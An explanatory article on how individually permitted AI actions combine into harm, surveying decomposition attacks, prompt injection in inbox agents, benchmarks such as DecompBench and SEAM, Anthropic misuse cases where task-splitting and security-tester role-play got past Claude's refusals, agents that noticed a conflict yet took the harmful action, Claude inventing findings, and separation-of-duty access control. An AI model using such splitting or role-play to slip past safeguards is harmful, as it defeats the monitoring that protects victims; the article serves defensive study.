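# Stopping harmful composites built from individually permitted AI actions

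## How permitted actions add up to harm

Composite harm is harm that individually permitted actions produce together. It matters more now that companies use AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps such as opening files, searching databases and sending messages. Suppose a shop's customer service agent is allowed to read customer records, so that it can answer questions about orders, and to send email outside the company, so that it can reach customers. If the agent reads the records and emails them to a stranger, it leaks them without exceeding either permission.

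*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) describes an office example. An agent preparing a summary for executives reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The company has authorised every step and nobody need have acted maliciously, yet internal salary data has gone out in the email.

The two broad responses are to limit what a single party may combine and to judge many requests together instead of one at a time. Separation of duty, an example of the first, requires at least a set number of different parties to take part in a sensitive task. Both responses work less well when separate parties collude or when one party poses as several.

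### Actions, permissions and completion sets

An action here is a single step by an AI system, either one answer to one question or one tool call, which is a structured command that the model writes and other software executes. A permission is whatever lets that action go ahead. In the shop, it is an access right that an administrator has granted. For a public chatbot, it is mostly the model's safety training, along with filters, which let some requests through and refuse others. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter test for tool calls. The agent must have access to the tool, and the call must also fit the authority behind it, the scope of the task, the limits on the data and the time at which it happens.

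The authority comes from a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an account or agent acts. The shop is the principal of its service agent. A principal can hold twenty accounts, and an agent can start further agents that work for the same principal, so counting accounts does not give the number of principals.

A completion set is a set of actions whose combined results make the harm possible, but would not if any one of the actions were removed. Let H(S) = 1 if the results of a set of actions S make the harm possible, and H(S) = 0 otherwise. Then K is a completion set when H(K) = 1 and, for every action x in K, H(K without x) = 0. The shop's completion set has two members, reading the records and sending the email.

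Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design rule for agents, gives a case in which three actions combine to cause harm. An assistant that manages someone's inbox may read messages from unknown senders, read the owner's private mail, and send messages out. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document or message as if it were an instruction from the user. A stranger's message could cause the assistant to gather private mail and forward it. The attack requires all three actions, because the assistant must read the stranger's message to receive the instruction, read the private mail to obtain anything worth stealing, and send a message to pass it on.

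Suppose a check in front of the assistant takes one action as its input and returns "allow" or "block". It must return the same answer for A whether or not B and C follow, because neither is part of its input. If it allows all three actions, the theft goes through. If it always blocks one of them, say A, it prevents the theft but also every harmless use of A. Of the seven ways to pick one or more of the three actions, only the full set is dangerous. Blocking A also rules out A alone, A with B, and A with C, which are half of the six harmless choices. Better judgement about A would not help, because A does not show whether B and C will follow.

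A check that records earlier actions can allow any two and stop the third. Meta's rule roughly allows an agent at most two of the three corresponding properties within one session, and requires supervision by a person or some other reliable means of validation if a task needs all three.

A completion set makes the harm possible but not certain. An assistant that does A, B and C in one afternoon is usually handling ordinary mail, so a rule that stops every completed set will also stop legitimate work. One harm can also have several completion sets. If the shop's agent can fill in web forms, it can cause the same leak by reading the records and posting them to a form, and a rule that covers only email won't prevent this.

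### Three situations

The simplest case is decomposition by one user, who splits a task that the model would refuse into requests that each look acceptable, then combines the answers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally distinguishes this from direct harm. A record of messages c₁, …, cₜ contains direct harm if at least one message cᵢ realises some harmful intent h by itself, in which case a monitor needs no context. In a decomposition, no single message does so. The paper also treats the set of harmful intents as unknowable in advance, so a defender cannot give the monitor a list of finished tasks to look for.

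A single agent's permitted tool calls can also add up to harm, with or without a hostile user. Jiang and colleagues ran five leading models on 56 adversarial tasks of this general kind. With no added defence, restricted data reached a forbidden destination in 25% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. Some of the tasks also involved prompt injection or injected code, so these figures cover more than pure composites. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who used a testing tool called ChainFuzzer to find 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools in 19 of 20 real agent applications.

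The best evidence on cases with no attacker comes from *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which presents 600 computer tasks in which the instruction and every screen are harmless on their own but harmful in combination. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. The session page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, but the client's record, on a different page, notes that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Agents built on open-weight and other general-purpose models from several developers took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the conflict in one sentence, the rates fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%.

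These agents had all the information they needed. They opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of the runs that required it, and models that write out their reasoning often noted the conflict but confirmed the booking anyway. A system can therefore have every member of a completion set on record and still fail to act on it, so a defence that mainly gives a monitor more to read may not prevent the harm.

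Finally, several agents or accounts may each do part of the work, so that no single transcript contains the completion set. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether work divided this way still gets done, using a set of hard cybersecurity exercises. A weaker model solved none of them alone, but solved 37% to 40% when it coordinated stronger agents, none of which had the whole task.

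Such a scheme is decomposition across several accounts if they all serve one principal, but it may be collusion if they serve different principals. Collusion is cooperation between parties that should have checked each other because they were separate. To distinguish the two, or even to know which records to compare, a defender needs linkage, which is evidence that several requests, sessions or accounts serve the same principal.

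### Monitors and their two error rates

A stateless monitor judges each request by itself, while a stateful monitor judges it together with earlier ones. The email example shows why a stateless monitor is not enough. A stateful monitor's memory can cover one conversation, one account or a whole platform. What Brown and colleagues call a standard monitor is stateful only within the current conversation, all of which it takes as input. It could catch a user who splits a task over ten messages in one chat, but would miss the same ten messages sent from ten accounts.

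Two rates measure how well a defence works. The attack success rate is the share of harmful tasks completed despite the defence, and the benign denial rate is the share of legitimate requests the defence blocks. Neither means much without the other, since a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues show this problem. Five configurations of proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, far less often than the other models. But three of the five finished only 24% to 66% of the matching harmless tasks, while the open-weight and general-purpose models finished over 91%. One configuration got its harm rate down to 0.2% largely by repeating itself until it ran out of steps. Only one of the five combined a low harm rate with a reasonable completion rate on the harmless tasks (84%).

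Researchers also count refusals and successful attacks differently. Brown and colleagues count a benign conversation as denied if it contains any refusal, which gives a higher rate than counting individual requests would. Some researchers count an attack as successful only if every step of the harmful task succeeds, while others require only that restricted data reach the wrong place. Rates are therefore hard to compare across studies, and comparing conditions within a study is safer.

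### What the experiments found

The finding that models judged safe one by one can be misused in combination goes back to *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It builds on a 2023 argument by Glukhov and colleagues that no refusal mechanism can ensure safety, because some malicious tasks can be split into harmless subtasks that a single censored model will solve. Jones and colleagues added a second model. They observed that many harmful tasks consist of a part that is hard but harmless and a part that is harmful but easy. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, can do the hard part but will refuse the harmful one, while a weaker model with little safety training will do the harmful part but can't do the hard one.

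In the formal model, an adversary has a set of models and a test r, where r(o) = 1 if an output o is the malicious product it wants. At each turn, the adversary looks at everything so far, chooses a model and a prompt, and receives an output. It wins if some output passes the test within N turns. With only one model in the set, this reduces to whether that model is safe, which is what developers usually test before release.

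In the main experiment, the adversary tried to produce working programs with a deliberate security flaw. There were 300 tasks, made from 100 programming questions with three flaws each. Llama 2 70B, an open model, succeeded in at most 3.3% of them alone, and Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, succeeded in none. Together they succeeded in 42.7%. The 3.3% comes from a control in which the adversary split the task but gave every part to the same model. Splitting tasks rarely worked by itself here, and the gain came from pairing models with different strengths.

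The size of that gain depends heavily on the weak model. Mistral 7B's success rate roughly doubled, from 24.3% alone to 49.7% with Claude 3 Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B's rose only from 25.3% to 31.3%. Llama 2 13B reached just 4.0% with help. Jones and colleagues acknowledge two limitations: GPT-4 judged both whether each program worked and whether it contained the flaw, and Claude 3 Opus generated the questions. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution. A fair amount of error by the judge would not erase a jump from 3% to 43%, but it might erase the step from 25% to 31%.

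One feature of the result matters for everything a developer might do in response. The frontier model never produced a malicious output. The harmful step took place in a model that somebody else had released and that the adversary could run privately, so the frontier developer's records would contain only part of the completion set. (Why request records do not show who combines the answers is a subject of its own.)

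The models in that experiment are now old, and they wrote text and code without acting on other systems. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark that tests agents that operate databases, code repositories, file storage and chat systems. Earlier benchmarks split existing harmful tasks into pieces, which often left a piece that was still plainly harmful. Kothamasu and colleagues instead designed their tasks to be split from the start. They catalogued 335 neutral capabilities, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 template tasks by hand. Each template is a graph of steps, with arrows showing which steps need the results of others. Filling the templates with particular capabilities gave 253 tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records.

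Every task had to meet four conditions: the full task is harmful, no single step completes it, each subtask is harmless in isolation, and the full task is too hard for a weak model without safety training. The last condition was tested on a small Llama model modified to remove its refusals. The model refused none of the 253 tasks but completed none of them.

A language model then split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. To check that the subtasks were harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues showed each one, without the others, to three guard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. The guards labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of subtasks benign, and a human check on a sample of 150 agreed with their labels 94.7% to 98.7% of the time. Even so, if the flags were independent, a 3% chance per subtask over six subtasks would give a stateless filter at least one flagged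 subtask to act on in roughly one task in six.

Seven agents attempted every task both whole and as a series of subtasks. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, the open-weight GLM-5.3 and some smaller models. The experimenters cleared the conversation between subtasks, as if each request came from a different account, so only changes in the files and databases carried over. The agents' own safety training was the only defence, and no monitor compared one subtask with another.

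| Results of Kothamasu and colleagues | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Refusal rate, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Attack success rate, six agents | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Attack success rate, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

An attack succeeds only if the agent passes every checkpoint of the harmful task, such as a particular row appearing in a particular database, so partial damage does not count. Refusals account for 2.8% to 32.1% of the split tasks that an agent did not complete. In the rest, the agent tried to do the task and made a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had lower attack success rates than their smaller relatives, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the logs and attributed the difference to overthinking. If that is right, the protection is accidental rather than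 a result of better judgement, and it could disappear as agents become more reliable.

The benchmark's tasks are all in English, nearly half involve audit tampering or financial crime, and the larger models ran only once. A bigger limitation, which also applies to the work of Jones and colleagues, is that the experiment begins with an attacker who has already decided to split the task. Both experiments measure whether splitting works but not how often anyone tries it, so an attack success rate of 68% could mean thousands of successful attacks a day or none.

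### Cases from real use

Evidence that people try to combine permitted AI actions into harmful ones comes mainly from AI companies' accounts of misuse of their own products. The best known is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

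The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework broke each attack into small technical tasks, handed them to separate instances of Claude, tracked progress and assembled the results. Each task, according to Anthropic, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that humans made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. But Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check what it reported.

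The case is evidence about decomposition, but it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting up the task. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive testing, and Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. Nobody can tell from the report how far either tactic would have worked without the other. The sustained nature of the activity, a property of many requests taken together, eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

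More recent cases come closer to separating the two effects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an actor in Iran used free accounts registered to 16 single-operator organisations to build surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards performed less consistently once the actor broke the work into ordinary-looking web-development jobs spread over later, smaller sessions. DecompBench shows the same pattern, though Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragmented requests.

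In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group split the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Safeguards blocked many requests but let others through. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why.

A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for help with price enquiries, tender documents and supplier lookups. Anthropic remarks that each request seems mundane on its own, which makes such activity especially hard to prevent. Yet the same person also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. At least some of the evidence was therefore in single documents, and a case that looks like purely composite harm in a summary may include individual requests that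 reveal the harm in the logs.

None of this evidence shows how often people combine permitted actions to cause harm. Anthropic states that the cases are its most notable ones and not typical misuse. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, but that count covers every kind of cyber misuse and includes only the accounts Anthropic caught. Someone who splits a task well is presumably among the least likely to be caught.

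The largest operation in the 2026 account is also the clearest example of one principal using many accounts. Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba a campaign to collect Claude's answers, and the reasoning behind them, as training data for its own models. The campaign fits the idea of a completion set less closely, because no particular answer was essential and the value came from the quantity, which exceeded 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

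## Static separation of duty

Under static separation of duty, an organisation divides the permissions needed for a harmful set of actions among several parties before any of them starts work, so that no single party can complete the set. This depends only on who holds which permission, so nobody has to watch the task itself.

The practice comes from accounting. Botha and Eloff's *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments* gives the traditional example of a cheque that needs two signatures. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists the idea, as "separation of privilege", among eight design principles for computer security. They credit Roger Needham, who pointed out in 1973 that a lock with two keys is more robust than one with a single key. If different people, organisations or programs keep the two keys, "no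 single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder cite bank safe-deposit boxes and the defence system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people both give the correct command.

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, traces the commercial version of separation of duty to a 1987 paper by Clark and Wilson, who wanted to prevent errors as well as fraud. A computer can check that its records agree with one another, but it usually has no sensors to tell whether a crate of goods reached the warehouse. If one person orders the goods, records the delivery and pays the supplier, the records can all agree even if the goods never arrived. Clark and Wilson proposed giving each part of the operation to a different person, so that a false record has to get past someone who handled another part. *Separation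 of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the rule now appears in the US government's standard catalogue of security controls.

### The policy and a worked example

Li and colleagues gave the rule an exact form. A policy names the n permissions that a sensitive task requires, p₁ to pₙ, and a number k, which is more than 1 and at most n. The policy holds when no k − 1 users together have all n permissions. If P(u) stands for the set of permissions that user u has, then for every choice of k − 1 users:

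P(u₁) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) does not contain all of {p₁, …, pₙ}

If no group of k − 1 users can complete the task, no smaller group can either, so the task needs at least k users. For the shop's customer service agent, n and k would both be 2, so no single agent may hold both permission to read customer records and permission to send email outside the company.

Li and colleagues take their main example, buying and paying for goods, from Clark and Wilson. It needs four permissions:

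- p₁: order the goods
- p₂: record the invoice and check it against the order
- p₃: confirm that the goods have arrived and match the invoice
- p₄: authorise the payment

Requiring four different people might be too strict, because the person who places an order could reasonably handle the invoice as well. Li and colleagues therefore set k = 3 for the whole task. They add a second policy, with k = 2, covering only p₁ and p₄, so that nobody can both order goods and pay for them.

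Suppose that user A holds p₁ and p₂, B holds p₃ and C holds p₄. Since k − 1 = 2, an auditor has to check every pair of users. No pair has all four permissions, so the policy is satisfied. Then B goes on leave, and an administrator gives p₃ to C as well.

| Pair | Permissions at first | After C also receives p₃ |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | p₁, p₂, p₃ | p₁, p₂, p₃ |
| A and C | p₁, p₂, p₄ | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ |
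| B and C | p₃, p₄ | p₃, p₄ |

A and C can now complete a purchase together. A could order from a friend's company and approve its invoice, and C could confirm a delivery that never came and release the money. Yet A still lacks p₃ and p₄, and C still lacks p₁ and p₂. Even the smaller policy holds, since A cannot pay and C cannot order. An auditor who checked each employee separately would find nothing wrong, because the change to C's permissions matters only when combined with A's. A stateless monitor misses composite harm for much the same reason.

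The number k also limits the protection. With k = 3, two dishonest employees cannot complete the task by themselves, but three who cooperate may be able to.

### Roles and mutual exclusion

Most large organisations use role-based access control, in which an administrator attaches permissions to roles rather than to individuals, and then makes people members of those roles. In the purchasing example, the Engineering and Quality roles both permit ordering goods, Accounting permits handling invoices, Warehouse permits confirming deliveries and Finance permits authorising payments. A senior role can also inherit all the permissions of a junior one.

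The usual way to enforce separation in such a system is to declare roles mutually exclusive, which in the simplest case means that nobody may belong to both of two roles. The general form is that no user may belong to t or more roles from a list of m. Li and colleagues use three rules for the purchasing task:

- Nobody may belong to more than one of Warehouse, Accounting and Finance.
- Nobody may belong to both Engineering and Finance.
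- Nobody may belong to both Quality and Finance.

The first rule requires three different people to handle deliveries, invoices and payments, which satisfies the policy with k = 3 no matter who places the orders. The other two rules separate ordering from paying. Under these rules, A can belong to Engineering and Accounting, but C, who belongs to Finance, cannot join Warehouse. The system can refuse C's new role without looking at A's roles. In effect, the rules replace a check on groups of users with a simpler check on each user.

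Whether exclusion rules enforce the policy depends on which permissions each role carries. If an administrator later gives the Warehouse role permission to authorise payments, A and any warehouse worker can complete a purchase together without breaking an exclusion rule. If a single role carries all four permissions, no exclusion rule can help, because a user needs only that role. Li and colleagues complain that much of the literature, including the American national standard for role-based access control, uses "static separation of duty" to mean the exclusion rules. An organisation that confuses the rules with the policy may keep enforcing them long after they have stopped serving it.

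*Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (Kuhn, 1997) works out when exclusion is safe for k = 2, where the aim is to prevent any single user from holding every permission for a task. Whether exclusion is safe depends partly on when the system applies it. With authorisation-time exclusion, an administrator cannot give one person both roles. With run-time exclusion, a person may have both roles but cannot use them in the same session.

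The answer also depends on whether other roles have the same permissions. Under complete exclusion, the permissions of a mutually exclusive role belong to no other role in the system. Partial exclusion requires only that each of the two roles has at least one permission that the other lacks.

Kuhn proved that authorisation-time exclusion combined with complete exclusion is sufficient for separation of duty, as long as the permissions for the task are split between at least two mutually exclusive roles. Each of those permissions then belongs to only one role, so a user would need more than one of these roles to collect them all, which the system does not allow.

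Partial exclusion is necessary but not sufficient, because a user can get the missing permissions through other roles. In Kuhn's example, roles P and Q are mutually exclusive, and Q carries permissions b and c. Role R also carries b, and role S also carries c. A member of P who joins R and S therefore has both of Q's permissions without joining Q.

Li and colleagues' purchasing rules do not meet Kuhn's condition of complete exclusion, because Engineering and Quality both have permission to order. The rules still enforce the policy, because each of those roles excludes Finance. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary. An organisation that relaxes it has to find every role that supplies a sensitive permission and make sure a rule covers each one.

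Kuhn suggests run-time exclusion for organisations that are too small to divide permissions rigidly, with audits afterwards to catch violations. Li and colleagues argue that run-time exclusion does not enforce separation at all. An employee with both the engineer and Finance roles could place an order in one session as an engineer, close that session, then pay for the order in another as a member of Finance.

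Exclusion also limits how an organisation can arrange its roles. No role can inherit from two mutually exclusive roles, so a system with any such pair cannot have a working "root" role that includes all the others. For example, nobody could hold a purchasing manager's role that combined Engineering and Finance.

### How hard the checks are

A system with role exclusions raises three questions, and Li and colleagues determined how difficult each is for a computer to answer.

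| Question | Difficulty | When to ask it again |
|---|---|---|
| Does the current assignment satisfy the policy? | coNP-complete | When a user gains a role or a role gains a relevant permission |
| Does every user obey the exclusion rules? | Efficient | When a user gains a role, directly or by inheritance |
| Do the exclusion rules guarantee the policy? | coNP-complete | When a role gains a relevant permission or inherits from another role |

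A problem belongs to the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a list of k − 1 users who together hold all n permissions. Checking the list only requires combining those users' permissions, but finding it may take far longer. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time.

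Li and colleagues show that checking the policy directly is this hard by starting from the set covering problem, which is known to be hard. The problem is to decide, given a collection of sets and a number B, whether some B of the sets together contain every element. They turn each element into a permission and each set into a user who holds the corresponding permissions, and they let k = B + 1. Some B users then together hold every permission exactly when some B sets cover every element. A fast method for checking any separation policy would therefore also solve any set covering problem quickly. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) explains informally that checking is hard because the checker has to consider every possible group of fewer than k users.

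Checking a system after a single change is not necessarily easier than checking it from scratch. In the conference version of their paper, Li, Bizri and Tripunitara (2004) consider a system known to be safe before one user gains one role. The checker still has to find out whether some k − 2 other users together hold everything this user lacks, which is the same kind of problem with slightly smaller numbers.

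Checking the exclusion rules is easy because each rule concerns one user at a time. For each user, the computer counts how many of the roles on the list the user has and compares the count with t. The work grows roughly in proportion to the product of the numbers of users, roles and rules. When a user gains a role, the computer needs to check only that user.

Checking whether the rules guarantee the policy is much harder, because the check has to cover every assignment of users the rules allow, including ones that do not exist yet. Li and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete even in the simplest case, where the rules only forbid pairs of roles and the policy only requires that no single user hold all n permissions. The problem is hard because several roles can supply the same permission. Finding a gap means finding a set of roles that one user could hold, with at least one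 source of every permission and no forbidden pair. This amounts to a logic puzzle with many conditions of the form "at least one of these three" and "not both of these two", which is a standard example of a hard problem.

If the rule about Quality and Finance were deleted from the purchasing example, one person could order goods as a member of Quality and pay for them as a member of Finance. The rule about Engineering and Finance would give the false impression that ordering and paying were separate. Such a gap is easy to spot among five roles but not among a thousand.

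The problem persists in newer access control systems. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) studies a successor to role-based access control that bases permissions on attributes of users and resources. It proposes an algorithm for analysing the safety of such systems, and finds that natural groups of mutually exclusive attributes are a significant obstacle to the algorithm.

### Small and large systems

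These results describe the worst case, and many real policies are far easier to check. When k = 2, the computer only has to check each user separately. When k = 3, it has to check every pair of users, and a firm with 20 employees has 190 pairs. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. That bank has about 800 million pairs to check when k = 3 and more than 10 trillion groups of three when k = 4.

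Even those figures overstate the difficulty for a task like purchasing. Only four permissions matter, so each of the bank's 40,000 users belongs to one of 16 types, depending on which of the four they hold. The computer can compare types instead of people, which leaves at most 120 pairs to check. The direct check becomes hard only when k and n are both large. In *A Multivariate Approach for Checking Resiliency in Access Control*, Crampton, Gutin and Watrigant (2016) studied the reverse problem, whether small teams can still reach all the resources they need when some staff are missing. They observe that the quantities that make such problems hard, including the number of resources, appear to be small in practice.

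For larger policies, exclusion rules have two practical advantages. Administrators seldom have to repeat the hard verification, because they change who holds a role much more often than what the role may do. The effort of verification also depends on the number of roles, not users, and the bank has about thirty times as many users as roles. Software for this type of logic problem handles most cases efficiently. Li and colleagues think the most promising approach is to generate the rules from the policy, which makes later verification unnecessary. But they add that a firmer comparison would require data from real systems.

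Small organisations are more likely to run short of people than of computing time. Suppose a firm has exactly three employees who handle purchases and sets k = 3, so that no two of them together hold every permission a purchase needs. Each employee then holds at least one permission that the other two lack, and purchasing stops whenever one of the three is ill. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* reports that it is also computationally hard to decide whether an organisation can satisfy both separation requirements and the need to cover for absent staff.

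### Harmless work that the rules prevent

Exclusion rules also forbid some assignments that the policy allows, and often no choice of rules can avoid this. Suppose there are four roles with one permission each, and k = 3, so the task must require at least three people. If the rules let a user hold any two roles, one person can hold ordering and invoices while another holds deliveries and payments, and together they can complete the task. The rules must therefore forbid at least one pair, such as invoices and deliveries. But this also forbids a team in which one person holds invoices and deliveries, a second holds ordering and a third holds payments, even though no two of them could complete the task. Each rule restricts the roles one user can hold, but whether that user's roles are dangerous depends on what the other users hold.

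Li and colleagues proved that when a policy requires at least k users to cover n roles, exclusion rules can match it exactly if k = 2, by forbidding anyone to hold all n roles, or if k = n, by forbidding anyone to hold two of them. For any k in between, every set of rules that enforces the policy also forbids some harmless assignments of roles.

An administrator therefore has to choose which harmless assignments to give up. *Constraint Generation for Separation of Duty* (Chen and Li, 2006) describes a program that lists every set of rules that cannot be loosened without breaking the policy. For four roles and k = 3, it found eight such sets. Four of them leave one role unrestricted and forbid anyone to hold more than one of the other three. The other four forbid members of one role to hold any other role, and forbid anyone to hold all three of the rest.

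The choice of rules can affect how many people a firm needs. Suppose every role needs two members so that purchasing can continue when any one employee is away. If the rules leave ordering unrestricted and forbid anyone to hold two of the other roles, the firm needs at least six people, two each for invoices, deliveries and payments. If the rules instead separate payments from every other role, five are enough. Two people make payments, and the other three each take a different pair of the remaining roles. The policy itself also requires at least five people, so the second set of rules doesn't require extra people in this case.

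Better exclusion rules cannot remove the losses that come from the policy itself. Fraud requires one person to order and pay for the same goods, but a static policy restricts permissions, not particular purchases, so an employee who is allowed to order a laptop cannot authorise payment for a desk that a colleague ordered months later. Each blocked payment of this kind adds to the benign denial rate, and a small office may have many. Neither Kuhn nor Li and colleagues measured how much legitimate work these rules stop in practice; their results show only which assignments the rules forbid.

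### Changes during a task and tasks nobody listed

A static policy can hold at every moment and still fail to separate the steps of a task. Li and colleagues describe a user, Bob, who has permission to order goods and places an order. An administrator then replaces that permission with one to authorise payments. Bob can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once.

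The journal version of the paper suggests two ways to prevent this. The organisation can clear all unfinished tasks that involve a permission before withdrawing it from anyone, or it can keep a history of who did what in those tasks. The conference version instead suggests giving a user new permissions only when that user has no part in any unfinished task. Dynamic separation of duty is based on keeping a history, so even a static scheme may need some record of the work if people change jobs while tasks are under way.

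The more serious limitation for composite harm is that somebody has to describe the harm in advance. Li and colleagues explain that a policy writer first identifies a sensitive task, then the permissions it needs, and then the minimum number of users. Companies know which steps to keep apart when buying goods because they have been buying and paying for them for centuries. The ways an AI system's permitted actions could combine to cause harm are much less familiar, and a policy doesn't protect against a completion set that nobody has thought of.

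A harm with several completion sets, such as the shop's data leak, may also need several policies. The sample company policy in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) bars an agent that can read the database from sending external email or making web requests. Whoever writes such a policy has to think of both channels, and an agent with a third would need another rule. Li and colleagues also assume that holding one permission never implies holding another. If the permission to run programs lets an agent send data over the network, a policy that lists only the email permission will treat that agent as unable to send anything.

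Permissions can combine across agents as well as within one, and *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing these combinations while a company is still designing its system. As with A and C, the analysis has to cover groups. It also has to establish which agents and accounts are truly separate, because the policy is based on the number of users, not the number of principals. If A, B and C are three accounts that belong to one person, the purchasing policy is formally satisfied, but that person can order the goods, approve the invoice, confirm the delivery and release the payment.

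## Dynamic separation of duty

Under dynamic separation of duty, one person may hold every permission for a sensitive task but may not use them all on the same piece of work. An employee who orders a laptop cannot also pay for it, but can later pay for a desk that a colleague ordered. A static policy would forbid the employee from paying for either one.

Li and colleagues explain that the system enforces this by keeping a history of each task instance, meaning one run of the task, such as a single order. When someone asks to perform a step, the system looks up who performed the earlier steps of that instance. If the new step would break the rule, the system refuses it. Otherwise it carries out the step and adds the person's name to the history. Bob, who got past a static policy by changing jobs between ordering and paying, would fail this check because his name stays in the order's history.

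### The voucher example

*Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) gives the best-known worked example. An office pays its bills by cheque in three steps. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the cheque. A different person must perform each step, so fraud requires two clerks and a supervisor to collude.

Each new voucher lists its steps and the role that may perform each one. When someone completes a step, their name replaces the role, so the list gradually becomes a record of who did what.

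Sandhu also lets a supervisor stand in for a clerk, for instance during a lunch break or a strike, without asking a security administrator. This would be dangerous without a history, because a supervisor could prepare a voucher as a clerk and then approve it. In the table, Tom and Harry are clerks, and Dick and Jerry are supervisors. The second voucher arrives while both clerks are at lunch.

| Voucher | Request | Answer | Prepared by | Approved by | Issued by |
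|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tom prepares | Allowed | Tom | – | – |
| 1 | Dick approves | Allowed | Tom | Dick | – |
| 1 | Tom issues | Refused | Tom | Dick | – |
| 1 | Harry issues | Allowed | Tom | Dick | Harry |
| 2 | Dick prepares, acting as clerk | Allowed | Dick | – | – |
| 2 | Dick approves | Refused | Dick | – | – |
| 2 | Jerry approves | Allowed | Dick | Jerry | – |
| 2 | Tom, back from lunch, issues | Allowed | Dick | Jerry | Tom |

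Dick can prepare one voucher and approve another, but the system stops him from doing both to the same voucher. Tom can issue a cheque for Dick's voucher but not for his own.

A voucher goes through a dozen steps at most, so its whole history fits in a small, fixed space. The bank account behind it may last for years and receive hundreds of payments from a few dozen clerks. If every payment had to come from a different person, the office would soon run out of people. Sandhu therefore proposes that an account's balance change only as a side effect of work on a voucher. The voucher holds its full history, while the account keeps only the names of the people who opened and closed it. Those names are enough to enforce another rule, that supervisors may not approve cheques for accounts they opened.

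Somebody still has to decide which item to attach the history to. The choice is easy in an office that already uses vouchers. But in the shop's data leak, the customer records and the outgoing email are separate items, and a history attached to either would contain only half of the completion set. To keep a useful record, the shop would first have to define a task that covers both items.

Sandhu also considered programs that decide whether to approve a payment, for example by checking that the supplier has delivered. Others had argued that a single program could then perform all three steps if its programmer did not also run it. Sandhu preferred to keep three separate programs and to bar any one programmer from modifying all of them.

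### Simon and Zurko's variants

Several rules are called dynamic separation of duty. Simon and Zurko (1997) sorted them into four kinds in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*. An invoice example from *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) helps to compare them. Somebody enters an invoice, somebody verifies the goods and the price, and somebody authorises the payment. Clerks may only enter invoices, purchasing officers may also verify the goods and the price, and supervisors may do all three.

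Nash and Poland propose object-based separation, under which a user may perform a step on an item only if the user has authority for that type of step and has performed no other step on that item. A supervisor can enter one invoice, verify a second and authorise a third. They regard this as normal office practice, in which an idle purchasing officer helps with a backlog of data entry but never verifies an invoice he entered.

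Operational separation restricts permissions instead. One person may hold several roles, as long as those roles together do not permit every action in the task. A purchasing officer can enter and verify the same invoice, which the object-based rule forbids, but somebody else must pay it. No supervisor may hold all three permissions, even to use them on different invoices. Simon and Zurko classify this rule as dynamic, although its effect is close to that of a static policy with k = 2.

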